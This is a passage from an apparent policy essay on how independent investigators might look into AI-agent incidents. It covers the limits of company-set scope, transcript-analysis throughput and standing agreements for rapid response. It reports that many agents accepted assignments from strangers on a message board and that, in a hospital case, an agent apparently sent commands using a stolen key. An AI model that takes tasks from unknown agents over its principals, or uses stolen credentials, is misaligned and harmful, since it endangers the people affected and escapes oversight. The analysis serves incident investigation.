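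The terms did much more damage to the search for causes. One researcher mentioned that agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why so many accepted assignments from strangers on the message board. This was an obvious lead, but following it was out of scope. If the training was responsible, other models trained the same way might behave similarly, and an official deciding whether to lift a halt would want to know about that risk. The critics are therefore right that an invited investigator is not enough for that decision, at least while the company chooses the questions.

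A law could fix the scope and the editing and still not speed up the work in the first hours. OpenAI and the researchers needed nine days to reach an agreement, but AI agents can read the transcripts quickly. By the third visit, OpenAI was letting the researchers' agents process 400 million tokens a minute, up from 40 million at first. If the roughly 1,300 transcripts averaged five million tokens each, one pass would take nearly three hours at the first rate and about 16 minutes at the last. People would still have to check the results, and in practice that checking took much longer.

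An investigator could help on the first night if the companies settled the terms in advance. The agreement would need to name someone at each company who answers the phone at any hour and can preserve records without waiting for lawyers. It would also need to cover the analysis tools, because OpenAI's cyber safeguards initially hindered the researchers, much as other companies' safeguards had blocked Hugging Face. In the hospital case, an investigator with such an agreement could call the provider at a quarter to five, give it the stolen key and the times of ten commands, and ask only whether one of its agents sent them and what that agent had been told to do.
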